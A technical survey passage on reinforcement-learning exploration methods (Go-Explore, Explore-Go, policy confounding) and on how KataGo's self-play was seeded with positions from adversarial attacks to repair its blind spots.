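Ecoffet and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up an object and put it on a target shelf. Two of the four shelves are behind latched doors, and the robot gets a reward only when the object is on the target shelf. The cells record roughly where the gripper is, whether it is touching or grasping the object, whether the object is on the shelf, and how far any door and latch have moved.

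The exploration phase found successful routes to every shelf within 20 million frames. Robustification then produced reliable policies in 198 of 200 runs, with fewer than 2 billion frames each. PPO alone never received a reward in 20 runs of a billion frames each.

A more demanding control added a novelty bonus to PPO, equal to 1/√n for the nth visit to a cell, with the same cells as Go-Explore. It found no reward either, in 40 runs of 2 billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues examined 20 control runs and found that in every one, the arm had closed both sides of the gripper on the object at least once. But in 18 of them, it had done so at most a tenth as often as it had touched the object, even though the rarer event earned a larger bonus. The arm could grasp the object by chance but couldn't reliably do it again, as derailment predicts. However, the control had no archive and couldn't restore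 states, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of remembering a state from the benefit of restoring it directly.

### Learning to return

Policy-based Go-Explore trains a network with PPO to return to archived cells, instead of restoring saved simulator states. The network receives the current screen and a target cell. Distant targets are too hard for it to reach directly, so it follows the archived route one cell at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell on the route, or any of the nine after that, and a reward of 3 for reaching the last cell on the route. If it gets stuck, its actions gradually become more random until it moves on.

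An agent that learns to return to archived states has to play its way back before every search. For comparison, Lehman and colleagues found that restoring states solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster than replaying the stored actions. Learning to return also takes computation and adds many settings to tune.

In exchange, the network can help the agent explore. Half the time, the agent explores by giving the network new targets, some of them next to its current position and outside the archive. By the end of training, this method had found about four times as many new cells as random actions had. An agent that has learned to cross one kind of obstacle doesn't have to relearn how when it meets the next. Returning to archived states also led to new cells, about twice as many as random exploration found.

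The method also trains with randomness from the beginning, so it doesn't need a robustification phase. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with an overpass some distance away. If the robot can save its progress after every lucky dash between cars, it will soon have a short route straight across. The archive prefers shorter routes, so this route replaces the one over the overpass, even though no policy could repeat it in different traffic. A robot that has to walk back each time would rarely get straight across the highway and would be more likely to learn to use the overpass.

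With hand-defined cells, the policy-based version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 in Pitfall after 10 billion. Both scores were still rising but were far below those of the version that restores saved states, which used about 20 and 25 billion frames in total.

### Are the restores fair?

When Lehman and colleagues announced their results, other researchers objected that the comparison was unfair. Go-Explore had searched a deterministic game and could return directly to earlier states, while the other algorithms had to learn in a game with random disturbances and start every episode from the beginning of the game.

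The part of this objection about the finished policies was easy to test. The original networks had trained only with random pauses at the start. With sticky actions, their average score in Montezuma's Revenge fell from 35,410 to 19,540, or from 469,209 to 72,543 with hand-defined cells. After the team added sticky actions to the robustification phase, the averages rose to 33,836 and 281,264. The 2021 results all use this stricter test, so they can't come from memorising one sequence of actions.

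Lehman and colleagues replied that randomness during training should matter only in some applications. They argued that a simulator can nearly always restore its state and run deterministically, and that someone who needs a reliable rescue robot won't mind if the search for a solution was deterministic. They also conceded that they had not tested Go-Explore on the version of the problem that requires randomness throughout, and that another method held the record there. The policy-based version later filled much of this gap, but only with hand-defined cells.

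The sample counts remain hard to compare. Ecoffet and colleagues note that Go-Explore used 30 billion frames to Agent57's 100 billion, and still scored higher in seven of the eleven games under harder conditions. They acknowledge that restoring a state skips the frames needed to reach it, and argue that practical applications would skip them too. That is reasonable if the goal is to solve a task in a simulator, but it doesn't show that Go-Explore learns more from each frame of play. If replaying the routes made every search 45 times as long, as it did for that first level, the ten exploration runs would have taken 900 billion frames. The true factor could be quite different, but a factor of five would already bring those runs to Agent57's 100 billion.

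### A language model as the guide

Intelligent Go-Explore, by Lu and colleagues, keeps the loop but uses a language model, GPT-4, to make its decisions. The model picks the most promising state from a numbered list of the archive, chooses the actions to try from there, and decides which of the resulting states are interesting enough to keep. The method restores states as before. The model's weights don't change, so the result is a solution to one problem rather than a trained policy.

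They tested this on puzzles and text games. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In a hard BabyAI task, an agent has to place one object next to another in a grid it can only partly see. In the Cooking Game, it has to find ingredients in a maze of rooms and prepare a meal by typing commands. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when simpler rules replace the model's decisions:

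| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes all decisions | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Archive keeps every state | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| Random choice of action | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Classic Go-Explore with visit counts | 38 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing good actions matters most in all three tasks. Choosing a good starting state makes little difference in the Game of 24, which takes only three moves, and more in the longer tasks. This difference is clear only in BabyAI, because the margins of error in the Cooking Game overlap with 25 runs per version. The classic version's poor results are weak evidence of its usual performance, because it had 150 operations in the Game of 24 and 250 steps in BabyAI, compared with billions of frames in Atari. The step counts don't include the computation used by a large language model at every decision.

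### Newer ways to choose from an archive

Most later work keeps the archive and changes the rule for choosing states from it. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) describes Go-Explore, its language-model version (Intelligent Go-Explore) and several related methods as one procedure with interchangeable parts. It criticises Intelligent Go-Explore for never defining what makes a state "promising", and instead has the language model judge states against a global model of the environment.

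*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) chooses starts mainly by reward. It archives the 1,000 highest-scoring states along with the initial ones, and favors states that have led to a high-scoring successor. Expanding a state lowers the exploration bonus of all its ancestors, which keeps the search from concentrating on the descendants of one successful state. Go-Explore, by contrast, keeps a new cell however low its score. Ranking by reward makes sense if partial progress earns a score, but it wouldn't help in the robot task, where only the last state earns a reward.

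*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with the original, adding a single term to Go-Explore's selection rule. Visit counts guide the search poorly in large archives. If 10,000 cells have similar weights and only one is next to an undiscovered door, the search picks that cell about once in 10,000 tries, and less often as the archive grows. TopoExplore looks for holes, which are unvisited regions completely surrounded by visited cells, and gives extra weight to the cells around their edges. Each failed attempt to enter a hole from a cell reduces that cell's share of the extra weight. After enough failures from all sides, the algorithm treats the region as solid and searches elsewhere.

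On 189 small test worlds, TopoExplore found the goal in 167 and Go-Explore in 152. In the worlds where both succeeded, TopoExplore took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore took 186,000. Carlson also created this benchmark, which suits TopoExplore because many of its worlds have enclosed chambers. Montezuma's Revenge has few such regions, and there TopoExplore usually entered a surrounded room sooner but did not score better.

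### Finding reward and transferring to new contexts

Go-Explore was built to find reward, and Ecoffet and colleagues do not test whether its policies transfer to new contexts. They test each policy on the same game or shelf that the search explored. Sticky actions and random pauses change how an episode unfolds, but not the layout or the goal. The 2018 agents went beyond their demonstrations in Montezuma's Revenge, solving 29 levels on average, but the levels after the third are nearly identical.

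Carlson does test new contexts, using a version of TopoExplore for simulated indoor navigation in which the agent walks to its chosen starting points instead of restoring them. A navigation policy fine-tuned on the resulting routes succeeded 58% more often in unseen scenes than one fine-tuned on shortest-path demonstrations. This suggests that exploratory routes can be better training data than efficient ones. It doesn't show how much the choice of starting points contributed, because the two sets of routes also differ in what the agent did after reaching a starting point.

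## Explore-Go: a pure-exploration phase before each training episode

Go-Explore returns to an archived state and explores from there. In Explore-Go, the method of Weltevrede and colleagues, the agent explores first and then learns to solve the task from wherever it ends up. Unlike Go-Explore, Explore-Go is meant to improve performance in contexts that were absent from training, where an agent can fail even after learning its training task perfectly.

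### When the route gives away the answer

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this failure in a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then walks to the far end, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. The goal that matches the signal gives a reward of 1, the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its network receives the last ten observations, so the agent can still use the signal later.

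A well-trained agent goes up at the start if the signal is green and follows the top row to the green goal. If the signal is purple, it goes down and follows the bottom row. As long as the two routes never overlap, the agent's location after the first step shows which signal it saw, so the network can then ignore the signal without losing any reward.

For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from one row to the other. An agent that relies on its location then walks to the wrong goal. They trained agents with PPO and averaged the results over ten runs. The return in the icy maze rose at first, along with the return in training, but fell once the agents had settled on one route for each signal.

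To check the cause, Suau and colleagues swapped the signal in the agent's recent observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect in the top right corner, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps this effect had vanished, while the effect at the start of the maze had grown. The agents had first learned to use the signal in that corner and then stopped using it there.

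Suau and colleagues call this phenomenon policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the features of state s that the agent takes into account, for example only its location. A policy π confounds these features if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the probabilities of the next features differ in the same way. The left side is the reward in the states with these features that π actually visits. On the right, "do" means setting the features by intervention and considering every state that has them, whether or not π visits it. Under the best policy, an agent at the green goal always receives 1. If someone puts it there regardless of the signal, it may receive 1 or −1. A reset is an intervention of this kind, which is one reason to expect that new starts could help.

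The problem doesn't depend on memory. In a second maze, the agent sees its row and column at every step, but its best route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in. It then fails when an obstacle forces it into the bottom row.

Off-policy learning can prevent the failure if the replay buffer is large enough. Suau and colleagues tested a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, the DQN still performed optimally in the altered mazes long after it had settled on a route. Its performance dropped when the buffer held only 10,000, because recent and very similar episodes filled it.

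Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline for PPO in both of these mazes, but not in a third task, Key2Door. In that task, the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. The test places the agent near the door without the key, a situation it rarely reaches by making a few random moves along its usual route.

### Giving more weight to rare samples

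Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proposes changing how the agent learns from its data. Policy-gradient methods can weight each action by its Q-value or by its advantage. With unlimited samples the two give the same update, but in a finite batch they don't. Suau calculates the advantages in Key2Door for an agent that looks only at its location. The table shows them for moving right from the last cell before the door, which is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it:

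| Chance that the policy picks the best action | Share of visits to this cell with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the policy improves, the common successes count for almost nothing and the rare failures count nearly in full. The general formula is

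A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where p is the probability of this state and action among all those with the same features, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. This gives the network a reason to keep paying attention to the key.

PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of the same three tasks, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly. But most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in every batch, which removes the effect, and agents trained this way failed again. Suau suspects this is why PPO failed in the earlier experiments.

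But weighting can only amplify samples that occur. In the last row of the table, at most about one visit in a thousand happens without the key, and a policy that never makes mistakes would produce no such visits. New starting states can supply them no matter how good the policy is.

### Small changes to a familiar game

Researchers had noticed this fragility before Suau and colleagues explained it. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues studied Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points for walking along each line segment of the board for the first time, while avoiding five enemies. They rebuilt the game so they could change individual details. For example, when they filled in a single segment in advance, the trained agent's score fell by a factor of ten, even though this change brings the player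 closer to finishing the level.

Some of their tests used states the agent could reach but normally wouldn't, such as the middle of a human's game or the result of 10 or 20 random actions. Others used states that no sequence of actions could produce, such as a board with an enemy missing. In both cases the agent overestimated how well it would do, and larger overestimates went with lower scores. With one to four segments already filled in, or with the player in a new position, it often stood still. Agents trained directly on these two versions reached 77% and 90% of the ordinary score, so the changes had not made the game much harder.

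One remedy they tried, a forerunner of Explore-Go, was to train an agent that began each episode with 50 random actions. This agent did better than the standard agent in every test, and scored almost twice as much from human starting positions and on the modified boards.

### Reachable and unreachable contexts

A state is reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training. When observations contain all relevant information, a context determines only where an episode starts, so it is reachable if its starting state is. The distinction between reachable and unreachable comes from *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*.

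The test corner of the 5×5 grid is reachable, and so are the states the ice moves the agent to in the Frozen T-Maze. In Four Rooms, the agent can walk to any cell but can't move the doorways or the goal, so a new context is reachable only if its doorways and goal both match those of some training context.

An agent that acts optimally in every reachable state also acts optimally in every reachable context. Even an agent with a plain table of Q-values can achieve this, so Weltevrede and colleagues question whether "generalisation" is the right word. An agent that is optimal in every reachable state could still fail everywhere else. Kakade and Langford's bound gives no guarantee for unreachable contexts either, because a reset distribution over reachable states misses every state in them. Any improvement in those contexts has to come from how the network extends what it has learned to new inputs.

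The test contexts resemble the training contexts because both come from the same distribution. The problem is still difficult because the agent trains on only a few samples from that distribution.

### A cross with four background colours

Weltevrede and colleagues use a small example to explain why reachable states might help in unreachable contexts. An agent moves on a cross and must reach the centre. In each of the four training contexts, the background has a different colour and the agent starts at the end of a different arm. From the end of an arm, the agent can also move sideways to the end of a neighbouring arm. For example, moving right from the top leads to the end of the right arm.

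In the blue context the agent starts at the top, so the best action is always to go down. Each of the other colours is paired with a different direction. An agent that has learned the best routes therefore sees only 4 of the 16 combinations of colour and arm, and in those 4 the colour perfectly predicts the correct action. The network can get full reward in training by learning rules such as "blue means down", which don't help when the background is white.

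An agent that explores can reach all 16 combinations. It will see blue backgrounds on all four arms, with a different correct action on each, so the colour no longer predicts the correct action. The network has to use the agent's position, which is just as informative when the background is white.

The 12 additional combinations work like data augmentation, which means training on copies of examples altered in ways that don't change the correct answer. Here, the agent obtains the altered copies by walking to them.

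In *Explore-Go*, an earlier paper on the method, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) contrast this with the 5×5 grid of Jiang and colleagues. Exploring the grid teaches the agent what to do in positions it would otherwise not know. Exploring the cross adds examples of a decision the agent already makes, such as going down, against different backgrounds. They argue that such examples particularly help in unreachable contexts because they teach the network which differences to ignore.

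In the experiment, PPO trained for 50,000 steps in the four contexts, with 100 runs. It learned to solve all four but did not reliably find the centre on a white background. With Explore-Go, it learned more slowly, reached similar training performance and did significantly better on the white background.

### The algorithm

Explore-Go changes only how the agent collects its data. Each training episode has five steps:

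1. Reset the environment as usual and draw a number k uniformly between 0 and a fixed maximum K.
2. Follow a pure-exploration policy, which ignores the task's reward, for k steps.
3. Treat the resulting state as the start of the episode, and clear the agent's memory if it has one.
4. Let the agent act as it normally would, including its usual exploration, until the episode ends.
5. Train the agent only on the steps from step 4.

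If the episode ends during the exploration phase, it contributes no training data for the main agent. There is no exploration phase in tests.

Drawing k at random spreads the starts more evenly, from states close to the ordinary start to distant ones. However, few episodes then begin exactly at the ordinary start. With K = 50, only about one episode in 50 has k = 0.

The pure-exploration policy can be very simple. On the cross it takes random actions, and a single random action at the end of an arm leads to another arm half the time. Four Rooms needs more purposeful exploration, so the explorer earns a reward of 1/√N the first time it takes an action in a given state during an episode, where N is the number of times that action has occurred in that state over all of training. Repeating the action in that state earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The DQN agent already estimates these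 novelty rewards separately from the task's reward, so it can explore by following the novelty estimates alone. PPO needs a second agent for the exploration phase, and that agent trains on the steps that the main agent discards.

Clearing the memory in step 3 makes the new start look like an ordinary one, but in the Frozen T-Maze it would also erase the signal the agent saw at the start, and no policy could then do better than guess. Explore-Go as described would therefore not fix the problem in the Frozen T-Maze, the example that best illustrates it. The method suits tasks where the agent can still observe, or find out again, what it needs to know.

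### Why the exploration steps are discarded

PPO can't learn from the exploration steps, because a different policy chose the actions. It can still learn from all the later steps, because changing the start state leaves that data on-policy. EDE, the exploration method of Jiang and colleagues, works only with off-policy learners.

DQN could use the exploration steps, since it can learn from any policy's actions, but its targets for those steps would often be wrong. Suppose the explorer moves from state s to state s′ and then goes left. The agent would go right in s′ because its network estimates that action's value at 0.9, but the best achievable value there is 0.2. Q-learning calculates its target for s from the highest estimate in s′, so with γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target is about 0.89 when it should be about 0.20. The explorer's data can't correct the estimate for going right,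 because the explorer went left. If the agent instead follows its own policy from s, it goes right in s′, receives a low return and lowers its estimate.

Wrong targets could undo part of the benefit of seeing more states. Suppose the agent's value estimates favour going up from the left arm of the cross when the background is blue, although the centre is to the right. This example still contradicts the rule "blue means down", but to fit it the network has to learn a false rule about one colour in one place. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore expect the best results when an agent trains on many reachable states and has accurate values for them.

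### The cost in steps

The exploration phase lasts K/2 steps on average. If K = 50 and each episode continues for 25 steps after this phase, the main agent uses only half of all steps.

The proportion of steps spent exploring also grows as the agent improves, so each step of training data takes more environment steps to collect. An agent that often runs into a limit of 100 steps spends about a quarter of each episode exploring. Once it needs only 10 steps to reach the goal, the exploration phase takes up 25 of every 35 steps, or 71%. Restoring a saved state would avoid this, but Explore-Go is designed to work without a save function.

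The comparisons below count these steps, so Explore-Go has less data to train on than the methods it is compared with, and a better result can't be due to a larger step budget.

### Coverage and value error in Four Rooms

The main experiments use Four Rooms with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Each method was run 20 times for 8 million steps. Weltevrede and colleagues tuned the standard versions of DQN and PPO on a separate set of unreachable contexts. They kept these settings for Explore-Go and chose K = 50 from three candidates. Explore-Go improved the test performance of both algorithms.

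Four Rooms is small enough that researchers can list every reachable state and calculate its true value. They can then measure the value error, the gap between the network's estimate and the best possible return, averaged over all reachable states. In a first test, Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random transitions to DQN's replay buffer. Training performance hardly changed and test performance improved slightly, but the value error went up. The added coverage helped even though the values became less accurate, which raises the question of whether it would help more with accurate values.

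They then compared Explore-Go with exploration that continues throughout training. The idea comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose full method is called Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE). EDE directs the agent towards states where more data would reduce its uncertainty. To find these states, it trains several copies of the part of the network that predicts returns, each with different initial weights and on different batches. Each copy predicts a distribution of returns as a list of quantiles.

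If two copies with two quantiles each both predict returns of 0 and 2, their predictions match, and the spread reflects variation in the outcome that more data won't remove. If one predicts 0 and 0 while the other predicts 2 and 2, neither predicts any variation, but their predictions differ, so at least one has more to learn. EDE measures this disagreement by taking the variance between copies for each quantile and averaging over the quantiles, which gives 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The distinction matters in contextual tasks because an agent that can't tell which context it is in will face uncertain returns however much it explores. Jiang and colleagues report that EDE was the first model-free method based on value estimates to achieve state-of-the-art results on Procgen and Crafter, two benchmarks with randomly generated levels.

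Weltevrede and colleagues tested only one component of EDE, temporally equalised exploration (TEE), which gives each parallel copy of the environment a fixed exploration strength throughout training. Their version uses 50 copies with strengths from about 0.03 to 0.45, while ordinary DQN uses 0.01.

TEE tried a larger share of the possible state-action pairs than Explore-Go did, but its value error was significantly higher and it did worse in the test contexts. Raising the exploration strength of ordinary DQN to 0.5 similarly made the agent explore more and its replay buffer more varied, but its value estimates did not become more accurate, and it generalised less well than Explore-Go.

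These comparisons are consistent with the proposed trade-off between coverage and value error, but they don't establish it, because the methods also differ in other ways. For example, Explore-Go changes how often the agent practises from each part of the maze. The comparisons also don't show that Explore-Go beats the full EDE method, since they leave out its ensemble.

A test in the appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of value error. It keeps Explore-Go's starts but adds the exploration steps to DQN's replay buffer. Value error rose and test performance fell, even though the agent now trained on all the data it had collected. Inaccurate targets are a plausible explanation, but the added steps also leave less room in each batch for the agent's own attempts to solve the task. If the added steps make up half of the buffer, only half of each batch comes from those attempts. Weltevrede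 and colleagues write that their results don't fully isolate or prove the trade-off.

The choice of K had little effect on the performance of DQN or PPO, except that very small or very large values made it worse. A short exploration phase leaves the agent close to its ordinary start, and a long one uses up most of the episode.

### Results in other environments

The table summarises the effect of Explore-Go in all the experiments. "Higher" means that the algorithm did clearly better in the test contexts with Explore-Go than without it.

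| Environment | Training contexts | Algorithm | Runs | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | PPO | 100 | higher |
| Four Rooms | 200 | DQN and PPO | 20 | higher |
| ViZDoom | 4 goal positions | asynchronous PPO | 10 or 20 | higher |
| Finger Turn and Reacher, numerical input | 5 | Soft Actor-Critic | 30 | slightly higher, possibly by chance |
| Finger Turn, images | 30 | Soft Actor-Critic with cropped images | 10 | higher |
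| Reacher, images | 30 | Soft Actor-Critic with cropped images | 10 | no clear gain |
| Procgen, 16 games | 200 levels per game | PPO | 5 | higher in 3 games, lower in 2 |

ViZDoom is based on the video game Doom. The agent sees the world in first person and has to find a green vest in a maze. The vest was in one of 4 places during training and one of 14 in the test. The exploration phase lasted up to 200 steps, out of at most 525 in an episode. Agents with and without Explore-Go did about equally well in training, but those with Explore-Go did significantly better in the test. (The paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number of runs.) The exploration phase helped even though the agent's starting position and direction already varied between episodes.

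Finger Turn and Reacher are simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In both, the agent has to move part of a simulated body to a target, and random actions are enough for exploration. The algorithm for images already augmented its data by cropping each image at random. Explore-Go still improved the results on Finger Turn, so the states it adds must provide something that cropping doesn't. The gain was clearer with images than with short lists of numbers, possibly because images contain more irrelevant detail that a network can overfit to. However, the two experiments used different numbers of training contexts, so comparing them doesn't test this explanation.

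The weakest results are on Procgen, in the earlier paper by Weltevrede and colleagues. Each of Procgen's 16 games generates levels at random, and the agents trained on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps. With Explore-Go, test performance appeared better in Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot, slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja, and about the same in the other eleven. With only five runs per game, these differences could easily be due to chance.

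The authors suspect that their explorer was poor. It earned rewards for reaching observations that a second network could not yet predict, which works well in single environments but often badly when the levels keep changing. In the three games that improved, other objects move on their own, so even an agent that hardly moves ends up in a new situation. In the other games, a poor explorer uses up steps and leaves the agent near its ordinary start. This explanation is plausible, but the authors did not test it with a better explorer. The later paper's positive results don't settle the question, because its environments are easier to explore.

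### Which starts to generate

In most of the successful experiments, the agent has to reach a goal state. In such tasks, almost any state the explorer ends up in is a reasonable place to begin. This may not hold in a game with limited lives or supplies, where an explorer that ignores the reward could leave the agent in a hopeless position. Unlike reverse curriculum generation, Explore-Go does not filter out such starts.

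The experiments by Weltevrede and colleagues also don't show which starting states would be best for generalisation, and they compare few ways of exploring. According to the theory of reset distributions, episodes should start where an optimal policy would go, because other starts waste episodes. Explore-Go deliberately adds states that no optimal policy visits in the training contexts, so that the network learns what to ignore. Some of these states are probably much more useful for this than others. On the cross, for example, a state on a new arm breaks the link between colour and action, but another state on the same arm does not.

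All reachable states in Four Rooms are known, so Explore-Go could be compared directly with training that starts episodes uniformly across those states, with no exploration phase. If uniform starts did much better, the exploration steps or the uneven starts would be limiting Explore-Go's performance. If they did no better, a simulator that can save and restore states could still reduce the number of exploration steps, by running the explorer once and reusing the states it finds for many episodes.

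## KataGo: self-play games started from positions it misplayed

Explore-Go produces varied starting states without any information about which ones will help. If someone has already found states that an agent handles badly, episodes can begin there instead. KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level in ordinary games, has trained partly this way since December 2022, after researchers discovered a type of position that it consistently misjudged.

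### Why self-play leaves gaps

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and how likely each player is to win. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the program's creator describes training as a loop. A search that uses the network to try out moves and replies plays better than the network alone. KataGo plays many games against itself with this search, and the network then learns to predict the search's moves and the winners.

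The amount of search is measured in visits. Each visit follows one line of play from the current position to a new one, which the network evaluates. With a single visit, the program plays the network's first choice. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo's December 2023 network is superhuman with 64 or more visits per move. A move with 10 million visits takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

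In self-play, both sides use the same network. If it never sets a certain trap as White, it gets no practice escaping it as Black. Legal moves can lead to the position, but the current policy doesn't reach it, as with the bottom left corner of the 5×5 grid.

KataGo's developers already start about 14% of self-play games from custom positions that rarely come up otherwise, such as those from a notoriously complicated opening sequence. This only helps with gaps in training that someone knows about.

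### Groups that loop back on themselves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

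A cyclic group is a large ring of connected stones with some enemy stones inside. If the opponent also surrounds the ring from the outside, the ring can run out of liberties. Its owner can often save it by capturing the stones inside, and a human can easily see this. KataGo tended to rate the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by following the group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the count for a ring with 6 liberties reaches 6 after one lap, 12 after two and 18 after three, and a group in serious danger looks strong. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu adds that a convolutional network would be prone to this kind of error because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Small rings, such as the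 stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Large rings that aren't safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to teach the network a more complicated method.

There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone. The best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most a point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the position completely differently. This doesn't show that double counting is the mechanism. Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general explanation.

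### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary began with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

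The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then forbade such passes and trained another adversary, which discovered an attack using cyclic groups. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits.

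In one typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group that looks dead, and KataGo later forms a ring around it. From move 74, the adversary slowly encloses the ring. KataGo could save it with simple moves until move 189, when escape becomes impossible. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until just before the capture.

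The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its method from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. More search helps KataGo, though not reliably. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which it had made a losing mistake at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five when it searched again with a billion.

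### Starting games inside the trap

In mid-December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, with KataGo playing both sides as usual. Wu had picked the positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding variations by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. These variations force the network to learn when a ring is in danger, because a rule like "rings are bad" would fit only some of them. Go players later found more configurations, and the share of games started this way rose to a few tenths of a percent.

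This mixes ordinary starts with a small reset distribution. KataGo can set up a Go position without playing the moves that lead to it, and the seeded games replace others it would have played anyway, so seeding adds negligible computation. KataGo's website listed about 408,000 new training games in one week of autumn 2026. At that rate, 0.08% would be about 330 games a week. Finding the positions to seed took much more computation. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 10% to 14% of the computation used to train KataGo up to that point, depending on the estimate.

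Within two months, Wu saw dramatic changes in how the network evaluated many cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the seeded networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used cyclic groups, in a slightly different form. Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise against later networks and also tried a different defence, iterated training. The table gives the adversaries' win rates in per cent:

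| KataGo network | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no cyclic seeding | Original cyclic | – | 97 | – |
| May 2023, seeded | Retrained cyclic | – | 47 | – |
| December 2023, seeded | Retrained cyclic | – | 65 | 27 |
| December 2023, seeded | Gift | 91 | – | – |
| May 2024, seeded | Retrained cyclic | – | 75 | 56 |
| Iterated training | Last in the series | – | 59 | 42 |
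| Iterated training | New, from an early version | 81 | 4 | – |
| Iterated training | New, from the original | 91 | 5 | – |

The visit counts are for KataGo; the adversaries always used 600 visits. Each network faced a different adversary with a different amount of training, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that seeding made KataGo worse.

The introduction to the paper by Tseng and colleagues says that retraining raised the cyclic adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, which seems to contradict the 65% in the table. An appendix gives 91% for the same adversary that wins 65% at 4,096 visits. Neither the 92% nor the 91% comes with a visit count, so both probably come from games in which KataGo searched much less, perhaps with the 512 visits it used at the end of the adversary's training.

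In February 2024, KataGo's developer added starting positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0% at 512. But Tseng and colleagues retrained an older cyclic adversary for only 293 GPU-days, after which it won 56% of games against the May network at 65,536 visits. Seeding training with an attack's positions reliably stops that attack, but a new variant can still beat the network.

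### The gift attack

The gift attack doesn't involve cyclic groups. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started training from an early version of the adversary that didn't yet use them, and this led to the attack. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would then have to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

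KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer reports that changing the rule makes no difference to the network's predictions in these positions. The shape is fairly common in normal games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. So the network's training games often contained the shape, but hardly ever in a situation where the rule mattered. Measuring coverage by shapes alone would have missed this gap.

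The trap is only two or three moves deep, so more search corrects this error more easily than it corrects errors about cyclic groups. Older KataGo networks misjudge these positions too, so seeding probably didn't create the weakness, though it didn't help with it either.

### Training against a live adversary

Hand-picked positions depend on someone recognising what they have in common. Iterated training instead lets an adversary lead KataGo into trouble during play. Tseng and colleagues started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and repeated two steps for nine rounds:

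1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% against itself, until its results stop improving.
2. Train the adversary against the new KataGo until it wins often enough or reaches a limit on computation.

KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play, but only from its own moves in games against the adversary. A mixture of 82% self-play games and 18% games against the adversary therefore gives about 90% self-play data, the proportion that had worked best in earlier tests.

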